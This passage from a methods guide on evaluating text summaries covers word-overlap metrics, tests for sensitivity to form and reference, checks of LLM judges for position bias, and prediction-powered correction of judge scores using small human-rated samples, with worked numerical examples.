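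A correlation near zero may exaggerate the difference, because deviations from a model contain a lot of random disagreement, especially with only three experts. The gap between the criteria is more reliable and suggests spending human effort on checking facts. All of SummEval's systems predate large language models, so the study can't show how well the judges would rate summaries written by current models or by people.

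### A task where counting words worked well

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) evaluated hotel highlights, which are short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description. There were no references, so each metric compared the highlight with the description. They tested whether the highlights with low scores were also the ones in which people reported errors. About 20 people judged each highlight in the first of two sets, and two crowd workers marked the errors in each highlight in the second. The table shows Spearman correlations, with signs set so that higher is better.

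| Method | 120 highlights, about 20 raters each | 496 highlights, two raters each |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a model that tests whether one text implies another | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Share of words found in the description | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.56 | 0.15 |

On the first set, simple word overlap beat most of the more complex methods. This is plausible for such short texts, because an invented swimming pool usually adds a word the description lacks. But the 0.63 figure applies only to faithfulness, and an accurate paraphrase also adds new words.

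The drop on the second set reflects the raters as much as the metrics. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and hotel experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the marked passages. LLM judges didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. An evaluator has to check the human ratings before using them to test a metric.

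### Rewrite a summary and score it again

To find out how much a score depends on form, an evaluator can change a summary's form while keeping its facts. Take the 41-word paragraph about the Harwick library, with the three short bullets as the reference. As bullets, it might read:

- Burst water main beside Harwick library floods its basement on Monday night
- About 4,000 local-history books damaged; council now freezing them to stop mould
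- Building shut until 12 May

It also helps to keep the form and add errors. The table includes a version of the paragraph with "school" instead of "library" and "June" instead of "May".

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 against the reference bullets |
|---|---|
| Original paragraph | 0.36 |
| Same facts as bullets | 0.53 |
| Original paragraph with two errors | 0.29 |

The new form raises the score by 0.18, while two serious errors lower it by only 0.07. If the same pattern appeared in a larger sample, perhaps 20 or 30 summaries from each system, an evaluator should not trust a 0.10 lead by a system that writes bullets over one that writes prose.

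This test is based on reasoning, but parts of it have been used before. Soumik presented the same chatbot answers in prose and in Markdown, and He and colleagues damaged good summaries to see whether their scores fell. A person should check that the rewriting has kept the facts the same and, if a language model did it, that the model has not added its own style. With an LLM judge, the test works best for criteria about content, because a lower coherence rating for bullets may be deserved.

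### Swap the reference

If the ranking of the systems changes with the reference, the ranking partly reflects the reference writer's choices. Rankings have shifted even when researchers drew another reference from the same collection. An evaluator worried about form should rank the systems again using a reference in a different form, then calculate tau between the two rankings.

The second reference can be a rewrite of the first, with the same facts, or a summary by a new writer. If the ranking stays the same with the rewrite but changes with the new writer's summary, the problem is more likely to be content than form. This test is also based on reasoning, not an established procedure.

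In the closest published evidence, Bhandari and colleagues found that metrics agreed less about a document's summaries when its reference used more words that were not in the document. Their CNN/DailyMail candidates were all extractive, so the metrics disagreed most when comparing copied text with a reworded reference. They advise caution with metrics on abstractive datasets such as XSum. Running two different kinds of metric is an easy first check, although agreement between them doesn't prove that either is right.

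### Swap the order and the prompt

An evaluator can check a judge for position bias by showing it each pair of summaries in both orders, as Shen and colleagues did with ChatGPT. If the verdict changes, the evaluator can count the pair as a tie. In the *Guardian* experiment, the verdict changed for up to about half of the pairs when judges made a simple overall choice.

Shen and colleagues also suggest comparing a judge's ratings from two prompts. One of their prompts asked for a one-sentence reason and then a score, and the other offered five described options to choose from. The more closely the two sets of ratings agreed for a system, the more closely the first set tended to agree with people's ratings. Across systems, tau for this relationship was 0.58 for consistency, 0.55 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so the check doesn't help identify unreliable relevance ratings.

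A judge with a stable bias, such as a preference for longer summaries, could pass both checks. Only human ratings can reveal it.

### Correct the judge with a small human-rated sample

An evaluator can have a judge score every output, have people rate a random sample, and use those ratings to estimate the judge's average error. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested an early version of this method on CNN/DailyMail summaries and answers to questions. The method reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%, because the metrics were weak and the raters were inconsistent.

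The modern version is *prediction-powered inference*. In its basic form, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score) in the rated sample

Suppose an evaluator has one human-written and one model-written summary of each of 500 documents. People rate both summaries of 40 randomly chosen documents, and the judge rates all 500 pairs. The judge's averages in the first row cover only the other 460 documents.

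| | Model summaries | Human summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 4.20 | 4.00 | +0.20 |
| Judge's average error on the 40 documents | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Corrected average | 3.60 | 3.90 | −0.30 |

The correction reverses the result. For a confidence interval, the evaluator also needs to know how much the figures vary between documents. Say the judge's difference has a standard deviation of 0.8, and its error in that difference has one of 0.7. The 95% interval is then approximately

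−0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.8²/460 + 0.7²/40) = −0.30 ± 0.23

or −0.53 to −0.07, so the human summaries are better by the raters' standard. Without the correction, the interval would have been 0.13 to 0.27, which is narrower but entirely on the wrong side of zero. With only 15 rated documents, the corrected interval would be about −0.66 to 0.06, too wide to name a winner.

### How many ratings, and of which summaries?

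Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human ratings per system and treats 15 as the minimum. The evaluator has to choose the documents at random, have people rate every system's summary of each one, and avoid using the same documents to improve the judge's prompt. How much the judge adds depends on ρ, its correlation with the human ratings. With m rated documents out of N, the ratings are worth about

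m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

ratings without a judge. If the judge's and the raters' differences in the example correlate at 0.72, the 40 documents are worth about 76. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge if it is below 0.2.

The correction is still necessary when the correlation is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. Scoring one system slightly too high hardly lowers a judge's overall agreement, and because a judge with high agreement makes few random errors, the extra points can easily look statistically significant.

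One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses synthetic data to show how a judge's preference for length can hide an improvement. The judge scored 60 pieces of feedback in a wordy and a plainer version, on a scale up to 25. It scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower, although its agreement with the human ratings was 0.83. After a correction based on 15 rated items per version, the plainer version led by 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true lead of 1.5.

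It is risky to rate only one system's summaries and apply the same correction to the others, though it saves work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that its correction remains unbiased when the rated sample differs from the test data, under an assumption it presents as realistic. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, spells out that assumption, which is that the judge's verdict may depend on whether an answer is correct but not on which model wrote it. The assumption fails whenever the judge favours one form and the systems write in different forms.

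Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Correcting each model separately put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, the right direction but too large a lead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with Qwen's. The study didn't test summaries, but the same thing could happen if an evaluator corrected a judge's ratings of human summaries using only its errors on model summaries.

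Even separate corrections only adjust the judge's average to match the ratings of the people who scored the sample. If those people give longer summaries higher scores because of their length, or mark true statements as errors, as the hotel study's crowd workers did, the corrected average will contain their mistakes.
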